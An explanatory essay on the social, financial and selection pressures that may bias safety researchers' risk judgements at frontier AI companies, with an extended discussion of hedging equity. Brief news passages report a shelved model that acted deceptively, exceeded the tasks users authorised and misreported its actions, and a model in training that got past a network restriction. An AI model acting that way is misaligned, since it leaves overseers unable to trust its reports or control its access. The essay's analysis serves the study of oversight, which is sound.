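# Social and organisational pressures on safety researchers inside AI companies, and how to reduce them

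## What safety researchers inside AI companies decide, and what can go wrong

Frontier companies are those that build the most capable AI systems of their time. In 2026 the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three employ safety researchers, who work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems. These include the people who write the company's risk assessments. Some safety researchers try to get a new model to misbehave in a test environment. Others build safeguards, or study what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer.

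These researchers judge systems that their employer wants to sell. The employer pays them, and many also depend on it for their friendships, their standing in the field, most of what they know about the newest models, and the feeling that their work matters. People inside and outside the companies disagree about how much this dependence biases the researchers' conclusions, and some of the researchers think it has little effect on them.

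### What the researchers produce, and who relies on it

Much of the work starts with test results. A tester gives the model a task, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software, and records how often it succeeds. Somebody then writes a risk assessment explaining what the results mean. A 30% success rate on a hacking test is not enough to decide whether to release the model. The writer also has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model to show what it can do, and how far to trust its safeguards. Competent people answer such questions differently, so a preference for a particular answer can influence the assessment.

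OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 rulebook for severe risks, sets two danger thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, this can range from approval to a request for more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, so everyone involved either works for the company or governs it.

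It can be hard to tell from outside who is at the start of the chain. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical side of this work (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

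Safety researchers also help set research priorities, and so help choose which dangers the company looks for. This may be the least visible of their decisions. If nobody studies a danger, there will be no alarming results about it, and a reader of the risk report is unlikely to notice the gap.

Safety researchers also make public statements in papers, risk reports, interviews and social media posts, and governments are among the readers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's safety practices correspond to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, links to the company's August 2026 risk report as one way it informs the public. Legislators and journalists mostly cannot repeat the tests behind such a report, especially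 when the tests concern a model the company has not released.

### Why the judgements matter in late 2026

In 2026, major decisions began to depend on these internal judgements. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested the model, but OpenAI had written the threshold and decided that the model had crossed it.

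Four weeks later, on 28 September, the company shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond the tasks users had authorised, and it did not always accurately report what it had done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised.

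Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the choice as a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model gave up less easily on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and someone had to decide where to set that bar.

In the other example, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain six weeks for safety and security work. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No accident had forced the decision, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei insisted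 it was a proactive step.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training that was meant to work offline got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI later halted training and evaluation of its most powerful models, as Mint reports. That failure was easy to recognise, whereas the decisions to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and delay Anthropic's next model depended much more on what people inside the companies believed about risks that had not yet caused damage.

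Outsiders can check little of this. A sceptical blogger points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original training date and the new one. The blogger still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed one to investors in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Companies including OpenAI have begun to let third-party evaluators (outside testers and reviewers) see more of their internal work, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes.

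A withheld model is decent evidence that companies sometimes act on internal doubts, even at a commercial cost, but it doesn't show how many doubts were overruled or faded before they reached a meeting. The companies' promises depend on the same internal judgement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise works only if the people inside the company would in fact come to believe differently when the evidence called for it.

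### A changed belief, a restricted statement, a changed group

Discussions of this subject often run together three things that can happen to a doubt. An invented case separates them.

Ruth is on a team of five that advises their company on releases. In tests, a new model occasionally hides what it has done. Ruth puts the chance of serious harm from releasing it at 10%, and her four colleagues each put it at 2%, so the team's average is 3.6%. The company postpones the release. Three months later the leadership asks again, and this time all five answer 2%.

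Perhaps Ruth has changed her mind. She may have studied three months of monitoring records and found that the safeguards catch nearly everything. Or she may have seen nothing new and gradually come to agree with the people she eats lunch with. Only the second case counts as distortion, meaning a change in a researcher's conclusions caused by the workplace rather than the evidence.

Ruth may still believe 10% but have stopped saying so. If her manager told her to keep to an agreed wording, this is a speech restriction, which limits what a researcher says without changing what she believes. If nobody instructed her, and she tells the meeting 2% because she expects disapproval for her real view, this is preference falsification.

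Or perhaps Ruth has resigned, and the company has replaced her with someone who had always put the figure at 2%. The average has fallen by almost half, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's average view caused by who joins and leaves. It can begin before anyone is hired, since people who think a company is reckless are less likely to apply.

The leadership hears the same 2% in every version. To tell the versions apart, somebody would have to ask Ruth in confidence, follow the same people over time, and track down those who left. The remedies also differ. Legal protection for employees who speak out could help if Ruth is keeping quiet, but not if her views have drifted, because then she has no concealed doubt to report.

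### Interests, shares and biased reasoning

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing or feeling dishonest. Someone reasoning this way accepts a welcome test result after one reading but rereads an unwelcome one looking for a flaw, and she finds one because most tests have flaws.

A conflict of interest is a personal stake that could influence a judgement someone is trusted to make impartially. The term describes a person's situation, not their reasoning, so a researcher can have a large conflict of interest and still judge well. Friendships can also bias a researcher who has no money at stake, by leading her to reason her way to whatever her friends think.

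The most familiar conflict of interest at AI companies comes from equity, the shares or rights to shares in the company that employees receive as part of their pay. Its value can change quickly. According to Scripps News, Anthropic was valued at $2 trillion on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, but at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. An employee's holding would have lost about a third of its value in less than two weeks.

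Promised equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI, left two months before his shares would have vested (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He told Axios that he therefore no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026), so he was not a safety researcher in the sense used here. Safety researchers face the same financial loss if they leave before their equity vests.

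A safety researcher's own findings might lower the value of her shares in the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a new recruit promised to arrange their finances so that they could comfortably leave, or see the equity lose value, and admitted "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why the recruit was comfortable taking equity at all, and argued that a basic precaution in such a job is to make sure that one would not lose a huge sum by concluding that further training or deployment is unsafe.

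One way to take that precaution is to hedge, which means holding a second investment that gains when the first one loses. Suppose a researcher's shares would fall by $500,000 if the company cancelled a release. If she also held a contract that paid her $500,000 in the same event, she would end up equally rich either way and have no financial reason to prefer one answer. She might not be able to buy such a contract, though, and her employer might not allow it.

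### Bias or learning

Suppose Ruth did change her mind sincerely, and nobody pressed her to. It is hard to tell whether she was biased or learned something, and this difficulty comes up throughout the subject.

In a 2023 review of jobs at leading AI companies, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reported that some experts it had consulted warned people to always assume their surroundings affect them psychologically. A new employee might, for example, come to think safety less important because the people around her think so, without hearing any argument she would have endorsed before she joined. 80,000 Hours thought this danger was smaller because the companies seemed increasingly concerned about the risks of AI.

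But employees also see things that outsiders do not. They work with unreleased models, read incident logs, and can ask the person who built a safeguard how it fails. Somebody who joins a company, studies all this and ends up closer to her employer's view has responded reasonably to new evidence. She may be unable to prove it, because the evidence is confidential. A colleague whose views have merely drifted toward the company's will sincerely give the same explanation, because people usually don't notice their own motivated reasoning.

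Amodei's second essay started a continuing dispute of this kind. He wrote that with the right choices the risks of AI can become "very small". Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, an independent forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk so low would take many years of slower development. The group does not think that anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to make a superintelligent system safe. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Nobody can settle the dispute by comparing the two sides' access and interests. Amodei has seen Anthropic's unreleased work and has a vast stake in the company. His critics have neither, though people who have warned of danger for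 years have reputations that depend on the danger being real.

Inside knowledge does not always reassure people, either. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Some of them wanted new training to stop, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Yet Lotz relays other reporting from the same month that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will safely hand authority over to superintelligent systems. That idea is hotly contested, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. The anonymous sources are a small, self-selected part of two large workforces, so their alarm does not show what the typical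 employee thinks. Alarm can also spread through a workplace without new evidence.

Social pressure to agree makes an insider's support for a release much weaker evidence to an outsider that the model is safe, though it still carries some information. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of researchers who examined a safe model would support its release, and that 20% would support the release of a dangerous one. A single researcher's support is then 4.5 times as likely if the model is safe. If social pressure leads half of the doubters to support release in either case, support rises to 95% for the safe model and 60% for the dangerous one, and the ratio drops to about 1.6.

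Her dissent, however, is just as strong evidence of danger as it would be without the pressure. Without it, 80% would object to the dangerous model and 10% to the safe one, a ratio of eight to one. With it, the figures fall to 40% and 5%, and the ratio stays the same. This assumes that the pressure pushes only towards release and silences the same share of sound and unsound doubts. In a workplace that rewarded alarm, dissent would be the less informative signal. Anyone applying the correction to a real company therefore needs some idea of how strong the pressure is there and which way it pushes.

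## How a workplace could change a researcher's conclusions

A company can put pressure on its researchers without anyone in it intending to. Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues this with a deliberately crude example, in which a company must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world, for no benefit, or give up 20% of its market share for certain. If the company aimed only to make money, it would take the gamble. The end of the world would be no worse for it financially than bankruptcy, and a 10% chance of losing everything is a smaller expected loss than a certain loss of 20%. The company could end up taking the gamble even if every employee preferred to give up the market share.

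A company could go ahead with the gamble without changing anyone's beliefs, by replacing anyone who objects with somebody who will comply. A single employee then can't stop the gamble, so objecting looks pointless unless many people do it together. Kovarik adds that a company loses time and skill when it replaces people, and recommends refusing anyway. Other mechanisms change what people in the company believe, or who works there. Kovarik offers these as proof that such a company is possible, not as an accurate description of a real one, and expects most of them to develop without anyone planning them, because companies whose habits happen to protect their revenue tend to outlast the others.

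### Who joins and who leaves

Selection effects continue after the most worried people have decided not to apply. Interviewers may prefer candidates who seem comfortable with the company's plans. Worried people who are hired may find the job more stressful than their colleagues do, and leave sooner.

Hiring alone can make a whole company wrong about a risk, even if the job doesn't damage anyone's reasoning. In Kovarik's example, a gamble has a true risk of 10%, and people's honest estimates of that risk vary at random. If the company hires only people who underestimate the risk enough to find the gamble acceptable, all of its employees will sincerely approve of the gamble.

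Departures have the same effect more slowly. In an invented example, a company has 100 staff, half of whom think its safeguards are inadequate. Each year 20% of these doubters leave, but only 2% of the others, and the company replaces nobody. After three years, about 26 doubters and 47 others remain. Surveys at the start and end of that period would show confidence in the safeguards rising from 50% to 65%, and a reader could easily mistake this for staff being reassured by evidence.

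Even if the company filled every vacancy, and half the recruits were doubters, the doubters' share after three years would be only 38%. In a fast-growing company, recruitment affects this share far more than departures do. If nobody leaves, the staff doubles every year, and one recruit in ten is a doubter, then after three years the company has 800 employees, of whom 120, or 15%, are doubters.

An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao, commenting on Kovarik's essay, wrote that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year they had worked there. leogao called selective hiring "very real", saying that many people who fear AI could wipe out humanity refuse to join OpenAI, and that people who care a lot often leave, largely because of the stress. leogao also guessed that the vast majority of the staff did not take that danger seriously. This is one employee's impression of the entire workforce,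 from the period of GPT-5. Safety researchers probably worry more than the average engineer.

Some doubters do join AI companies. Before starting at Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith said publicly in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) than he believed the median employee there was.

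Selection can also change the minds of the researchers who stay, because they hear fewer objections once doubters leave.

### Colleagues and their arguments

If five able colleagues have looked at a safeguard and think it works, a researcher would be wrong to ignore them. It is much harder to say how much their opinion should change hers.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is handled, which is odds of 1 to 4. Five colleagues tell her they think it is handled. She judges that each would be twice as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. She treats the five opinions as independent, so she doubles her odds five times, to 32 to 4, which is a probability of 89%.

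Then she discovers that all five rely on the same argument, which one of them wrote up in a memo last spring. If that argument warrants a ratio of 2 and her colleagues have nothing to add to it, she should double her odds only once, to 2 to 4, or 33%. She should still think the risk is probably not handled, although her colleagues' agreement had made her nearly certain that it was. If she had already read the memo when she settled on 20%, she shouldn't change her estimate at all.

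For a real team, the right answer will often lie between 33% and 89%. Five people who each checked the argument for errors provide more assurance than five who only heard it at lunch. If the five opinions rested on two separate lines of reasoning, each worth a factor of 2, the answer would be 50%. But colleagues rarely say where their opinions come from, and they may not remember. One of them may be confident mainly because the other four are. In conformity experiments, people sometimes agree with a group against the evidence of their own eyes, but this researcher made her mistake while trying to follow the evidence, because she counted some of it five times.

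The arguments she hears each day can mislead her even if she ignores how many people agree with them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are six good arguments that a safeguard works and six equally good ones that it doesn't, each strong enough to multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. Someone who heard all twelve would keep her original estimate. At work she hears all six favourable arguments, because the people who built the safeguard sit nearby, but only two of the unfavourable ones, because most people who believe them work elsewhere. If she starts at 50%, she ends up at about 84%, even though she has weighed every argument she heard fairly. To correct for the imbalance, she would have to guess the strength of four arguments she has never heard.

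Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith worried that working there might change his views in this way. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he wrote that the company might be something of an echo chamber and that people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they absorb the beliefs around them. He also listed groupthink among the risks of having so many safety-minded people at one company. But he declined to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', because he didn't see a strong enough reason to distrust what he might learn there.

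### Access, staff and computing power

A researcher's standing in a company affects what she finds out. People whom managers trust and find useful tend to get the most revealing information, such as early results from an unreleased model or a frank account of a failed safeguard. If she objects to every release, colleagues may stop inviting her to the early meetings, perhaps just because the meetings go faster without her. Her next objection is then less well informed, and her colleagues have better grounds for discounting it.

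A researcher who watches this happen to someone else may decide to save her own objections for important cases, which can be a sensible way to use limited influence. But each time she holds back, she has to tell herself that the problem wasn't worth raising. After doing this many times, she may come to believe that it wasn't a problem, and the workplace will then have distorted her conclusions as well as restricted her speech.

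Information about a danger can also be scattered across teams. Kovarik imagines a danger that someone would recognise only if they knew three facts, each known to a different team. leogao doubted that this explained much at OpenAI, at least at the time, because the company had rarely restricted information internally and the restrictions it did impose made little difference to how many people worried about extinction. leogao also argued that teams in any large company stop talking to each other unless somebody keeps working to prevent it. So the three facts might well stay with separate teams even if nobody wanted to hide the danger.

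Budgets influence researchers' beliefs indirectly. Managers decide which projects get people and computing power, and this determines which experiments researchers run and which results exist. Even a researcher who follows the results faithfully will end up with beliefs that depend partly on the budget.

leogao described how this looked from inside OpenAI. Work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, got a big boost if somebody could argue that it would make models more capable, or that it would prevent an embarrassing failure in a model the public was already using. More abstract work struggled. leogao thought this probably explained why so much research borrowed the vocabulary of alignment for the problems of GPT-5 and left aside those of far more powerful systems.

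Managers need not be cynical to favour commercially useful work. As leogao pointed out, a company has to favour work that is obviously useful to it or waste its resources, and the same habit held back abstract research on making models more capable. Some work serves both safety and commercial purposes. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defended reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as genuine safety research that also had economic value. This overlap makes it hard to show that commercial interest determined a research agenda, because a manager with no commercial interest might have chosen the same one.

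Well-meant safety rules can steer research and leave gaps in the evidence, just as sales targets can. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's main safety policy, describes the process in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reports that researchers prioritised a system for blocking dangerous requests largely because the old policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. He is unsure whether that goal deserved so much effort. He also worries that a focus on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, led the company to neglect more ordinary security.

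A researcher can allow for these gaps in the evidence if she remembers how it was produced. But if nobody had the computing time to look for alarming results, she would be wrong to treat their absence as a sign of safety.

### The stay-ahead argument

A company's mission can give its researchers a moral reason to want good news. According to the stay-ahead argument, the company is more careful than its rivals, so the world is safer if it leads, and anything that slows it down makes the world less safe. Many safety researchers entered the field out of concern for humanity, so this argument can persuade people who would never slant a result for money.

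In 2023 Anthropic argued that safety research needs the largest models, because many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. It said that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier, but admitted that the same research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues more directly from competition. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company adds that this has not happened yet.

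Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the earlier version as containing a commitment to pause. Karnofsky accepts that it gave people that impression, but points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. He thinks promising to pause unilaterally was never a good idea, because some companies not far behind would treat the pause as an opportunity.

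The argument starts from the claim that "we are more careful". Outsiders can partly check this by comparing what companies publish, what they delay and whom they allow to inspect their work. Employees are in some ways worse placed to judge, because they see their colleagues' good intentions at first hand but know their rivals mostly through products and gossip. If Kovarik is right, careful employees also do not guarantee a careful company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead, although he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

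A commenter on Kovarik's essay found it worrying that people at so many AI companies believe their own company would use power better than whichever one replaced it. Several of them could be right, even though only one company can be the most careful. If four companies differ in how careful they are, staff at the three most careful can each truthfully say that a less careful company might replace theirs. They would be wrong if their company's customers and researchers would go to a more careful one instead.

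Even if a company is more careful than its rivals, leading doesn't necessarily make the world safer. A lead can bring influence over regulation, early evidence of danger, and time. But Anthropic's 2023 argument was for staying close to the frontier, and a company slightly behind its rivals could still study dangerous models. Trying to lead may also push rivals to hurry, so that everyone reaches dangerous systems sooner.

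A company with a six-month lead could stop for four months to repair a safeguard and still be first. But if it would never stop for fear of losing its lead, the public gets no extra caution from the company having that lead.

The last part of the argument, that whatever slows the company down makes AI less safe, is true of some measures. A rule that takes months of work and prevents very little harm may not be worth adopting. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", partly because he expects rules that seem unreasonable to provoke box-ticking and a backlash. But a two-week test that exposes a serious flaw may be well worth losing two weeks of the company's lead. Nearly every safety measure takes time, so anyone who looks only at the delay will conclude that nearly every safety measure is bad for safety. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written after leaving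 Anthropic, Zarkesh (2026) says that believing the company is more likely to do good creates an altruistic case for keeping it ahead.

This argument about what a company should do can also affect what a researcher believes, because her findings influence the company's decisions. If she believes that a high estimate of danger would slow the company, and that slowing it would harm the world, then the high estimate starts to look harmful. She now has an unselfish motive for rereading the test results until they look better.

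Karnofsky describes a similar case at Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down on its own. He thought doing so could be extremely damaging to the company and would bring little public benefit. It seemed to him that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

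He is a senior insider who supports the company, so his report of the pressure is good evidence. His verdict on the decisions is weaker evidence, because the same pressure would have acted on him when he judged them. He also uses the experience to argue for removing the automatic pause, a change he had sought for about a year. Someone else could accept his account of the pressure and conclude that an outsider should decide whether a model has crossed the line.

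Other employees may rely on a simpler justification that doesn't depend on their employer being careful. According to leogao, people at OpenAI argue that if they didn't do the work someone else would, and that if OpenAI stopped, another company would carry on.

A mission can also lead researchers to give higher estimates of danger. People whose job is to prevent a catastrophe have some motive to believe that one is possible, and people who have devoted their careers to AI would like it to be important. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its expectation of rapid progress might reflect a bias from its own work.

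### How a group can misjudge its own opinion

In one version of Ruth's story, she told a meeting that her estimate was 2%, although she still believed it was 10%. If several people in a group misstate their beliefs like this at once, its members may not know what the others really think.

In a hypothetical team of ten, six people privately want to delay a release, but none wants to be the first to say so. Two would speak up after hearing one objection, and the other four would need to hear two, three, four and five respectively. When the manager asks for objections, nobody speaks. Each of the six goes home believing that all nine colleagues support the release, and the minutes record unanimous support.

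A month later the manager asks again. One of the two boldest doubters has accepted a job elsewhere and has less to lose, so she objects. The other now joins her, then the person who needed two objections, and so on until all six have spoken. An observer would see a confident team turn against a release within minutes, and might look for new evidence that had changed their minds, but there was none.

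However, the silence in the first meeting could have changed some minds. Each doubter saw nine colleagues who seemed to be in favour. If she treated their support as evidence, as the researcher with five colleagues did, she would have lowered her private estimate of the danger. She would then have had no hidden doubt to express at the second meeting.

Colleagues may stay silent about a disagreement without hiding anything. One reader of Kovarik's essay asked whether a taboo inside the companies stopped colleagues from discussing their disagreements about extinction. leogao thought no taboo was needed to explain the silence, because most people treat their job as just a job. They care about money, their families and pleasant co-workers, and don't settle deep philosophical disagreements at the office. Another commenter thought this was a poor explanation for OpenAI in particular, where many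 people had once held strong views on safety and had left.

An anonymous poll could help distinguish these explanations. It would reveal doubts that people had been hiding, whereas people who didn't care would have few to report. The poll could also ask employees to guess what their colleagues think. If 60% want a delay and the average guess is 10%, employees have underestimated how many of their colleagues want one. In a workplace where people admire worry, the same poll might reveal that some employees are hiding their optimism.

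### Testing the mechanisms

Critics have so many mechanisms to choose from that they can explain almost any observation. If staff are confident, critics can say the company selected or persuaded them, and if staff are worried, critics can say the worried ones haven't left yet. A proposed mechanism is useful only if it rules out some observations.

If researchers' average confidence rises only because of who joins and who leaves, each individual's confidence should stay about the same. A company could check this by asking the same people every year. If researchers defer to their colleagues, their estimates should differ more when they write them down before hearing their colleagues' views than when they do so afterwards. But researchers may also agree after a discussion because they learned from each other, so this test works best on questions whose answers later become known, such as whether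 outsiders managed to break a safeguard.

A commenter on Kovarik's essay suggested further questions for people with inside knowledge. Does it help a job candidate more to be agreeable or outspoken? How often do employees voice a serious disagreement, and how many of those who do are still on the same team two years later? Do risk teams soften their assessments when they talk to the rest of the company?

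One reply was that such questions might miss a real tendency. For example, a preference for untroubled candidates could affect hiring through "culture fit" without any interviewer being aware of it. The same reply included a warning against relying on this point too much, because someone could answer any finding by saying that the real mechanism was even more indirect. No result could then count against the theory, and we could learn nothing about the company from it.

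When someone disputes one way a company might put pressure on researchers, it is sometimes fair to propose a subtler one. Kovarik suggested that a company might fire dissenters. leogao replied that, apart from one complicated case, OpenAI did not really fire people for caring about extinction or acting on that concern, and that most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. Another reader then asked whether someone who worked steadily on extinction risks, without helping the company's products in the short term, would instead be sidelined or denied resources.

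Sidelining is harder to see than firing, but it leaves records. Someone with access to them could compare the computing time that supposedly sidelined projects requested and received with the figures for other projects of similar quality, and check what happened to their staff. If the supposedly sidelined projects and their staff fared as well as the others, the sidelining theory would be wrong about that company, and its supporters should say so before proposing another theory.

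## Why a financial interest is easier to offset than a social one

Before starting a job at Google DeepMind, the safety researcher Alex Turner tried to arrange his finances so that he would not get richer if Google took more risks with AI. Part of his pay would be Google shares, vesting monthly over four years, and he wanted to make "clearheaded decisions" about research and deployment. He discussed the problem in a published dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong.

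### Turner's Google shares

Turner first thought of declining the shares, but he hadn't realised how much of his pay they made up. Habryka thought many companies would dislike a request for a package without shares, and that Turner might get a better deal by hedging the shares himself than by trading them in for whatever cash Google offered.

Turner could instead agree now to sell the shares later. In the simplest version, a buyer pays him at the start and receives each batch as it vests. The buyer would depend on Turner staying at Google until the shares vested, even though he had already been paid and would gain nothing more from them by staying. Habryka suggested that the buyer pay for each batch when it vested, at a price fixed at the start, and that the contract end if Turner left. Someone would have to agree to keep enough cash ready for four years. An ordinary futures contract wouldn't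 end if Turner left, so he might have to deliver shares he would never receive.

Short selling would have been simpler to set up. Turner would borrow Google shares, sell them and buy replacements later. If the price fell, the replacements would cost less, and his profit would offset the loss on his own shares. But if the price rose a lot, he might have to buy the replacements before enough of his own shares had vested to pay for them.

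Turner preferred a costless collar. He would buy a put, the right to sell shares at a set price, and pay for it by selling a call, which gives someone else the right to buy shares from him at the same price. The put would protect him if the shares fell, and he would give up the gain to the call's buyer if they rose. He might still face margin calls, which are demands for cash when a position loses money. He also didn't know how long he would stay or how many extra shares he might earn. He could set up new collars later, but they might not lock in his starting price.

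Habryka also proposed that Turner record the current value of his shares in a spreadsheet and promise any later gain to a charity chosen in advance. This would be easy to run, but it would cost Turner a good deal of money on average, and he would still bear the loss if the shares fell below their starting value. Turner pointed out that if he wanted the charity to have the money, he would still have a reason to want the price to rise.

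The neatest solution was for Google to promise shares worth a fixed dollar amount on each date, but Turner didn't know whether Google would agree. Habryka wondered about starting a small fund to buy safety researchers' shares, and guessed that people would pay a premium of around 5%. He thought a buyer would be very hard to find for less than 2% and quite likely at 10%. Turner was definitely willing to pay 2%, though he wasn't very worried that the shares would change his judgement. He also didn't want to do tedious calculations every month.

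Then his contract arrived, with a reference to an insider trading policy that included "a prohibition on any Google employee hedging Google stock". Turner concluded that this probably ruled out most of his ideas. One commenter read the clause more narrowly, as a ban on hedging with inside information. Google's published code of conduct, last updated in January 2024, contains the same words and does not limit them to employees with inside information. The *Code of Conduct* of Alphabet, Google's parent company, also lists "a prohibition on hedging Alphabet stock". Both codes only summarise the underlying policies, which could contain exceptions, but an employee who relied on the narrow reading would still be risking their job.

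Besides wanting to prevent insider trading, companies ban staff from hedging their shares because they pay in shares partly to make staff care about the share price, and a hedge removes that incentive.

### What each precaution leaves

Suppose Ruth, the invented adviser who thought a model was too dangerous to release, has 4,000 unvested shares worth $100 each, or $400,000 in total. If she persuades the company to cancel the release, the share price will fall by 20% to $80. Her shares will then be worth $320,000, so her advice will cost her $80,000. The table shows who bears the loss under different arrangements.

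| Arrangement | Ruth's loss | Charity's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $80,000 | $0 |
| Collar with both options at $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Collar with the put at $90 and the call at $110 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Sale at vesting, with nothing vested yet | $80,000 | $0 |
| Sale at vesting, with half already vested and sold | $40,000 | $0 |
| 50% pledged to charity | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% pledged, and the employer adds three shares for each one given | $40,000 | $160,000 |

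The collar at $100 works fully only if Ruth keeps her job. If she leaves after half her shares have vested, she has options covering 4,000 shares but owns only 2,000. A fall to $80 would then cost her $40,000 on the shares and pay her $80,000 on the options, leaving her $40,000 better off. If the company fired her for objecting before any shares had vested, she would forfeit the whole $400,000, five times what the price fall would have cost her without the collar. The collar protects her only against a fall in the share price, so her managers could still take away her unvested shares by firing her.

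Selling shares as they vest is the simplest precaution, and several commenters recommended it to Turner. One estimated that an investor with fairly normal attitudes to risk should be willing to pay about 4% a year to avoid having so much money in one large company. But an employee who sells still has a financial interest in any unvested shares, and a company that grants new ones every year keeps renewing that interest.

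The effect of a pledge depends on how much Ruth cares about the charity. If she values a dollar for the charity as much as a dollar for herself, pledging half her shares leaves her total stake at $80,000, and the employer's match raises it to $200,000. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches employees' donations at up to three to one, and that the size of the company's giving depends on its share price. One employee says that relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity, and later staff get one to one on up to a quarter. A researcher who makes a pledge may therefore want the share price to rise just as much as before.

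These figures also assume that Ruth's advice decides the outcome. If her objection only raised the chance of cancellation by 10 percentage points, her expected loss without any precaution would be $8,000. Commenters made a similar point about Google, whose share price depends mostly on things like its advertising business and the wider economy. One, a self-described safety executive there, said they basically never thought about the share price in their normal work. The exception was public speaking, because a blunder could lower the share price but no talk could be good enough to raise it.

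Habryka replied that this could change. He said a senior safety researcher might have to tell Congress that Google should shut down its most ambitious AI programme, and he wanted that person to feel free to do so. He also argued that Turner should plan for success, since Turner might one day help decide whether to stop Google's research. Turner answered that he could adopt a more expensive hedge if he ever became that important, provided he still had the same values then.

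### What a hedge needs

Turner was worried about the shares, but one commenter thought they would affect him much less than having the job and wanting to agree with his colleagues would. Habryka accepted that the social effects were larger but thought they were "much harder to hedge". He said that anyone who could get rid of the social distortion in 200 hours should definitely do it, and that anyone who could get rid of the financial distortion in 20 hours should do that too.

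The figures only describe bargains Habryka would accept. He measured neither effect, so they don't show that social influence is ten times as strong. Turner could imagine spending the 20 hours talking to financial advisers and drawing up a contract, but it is much less clear how anyone would spend the 200 hours.

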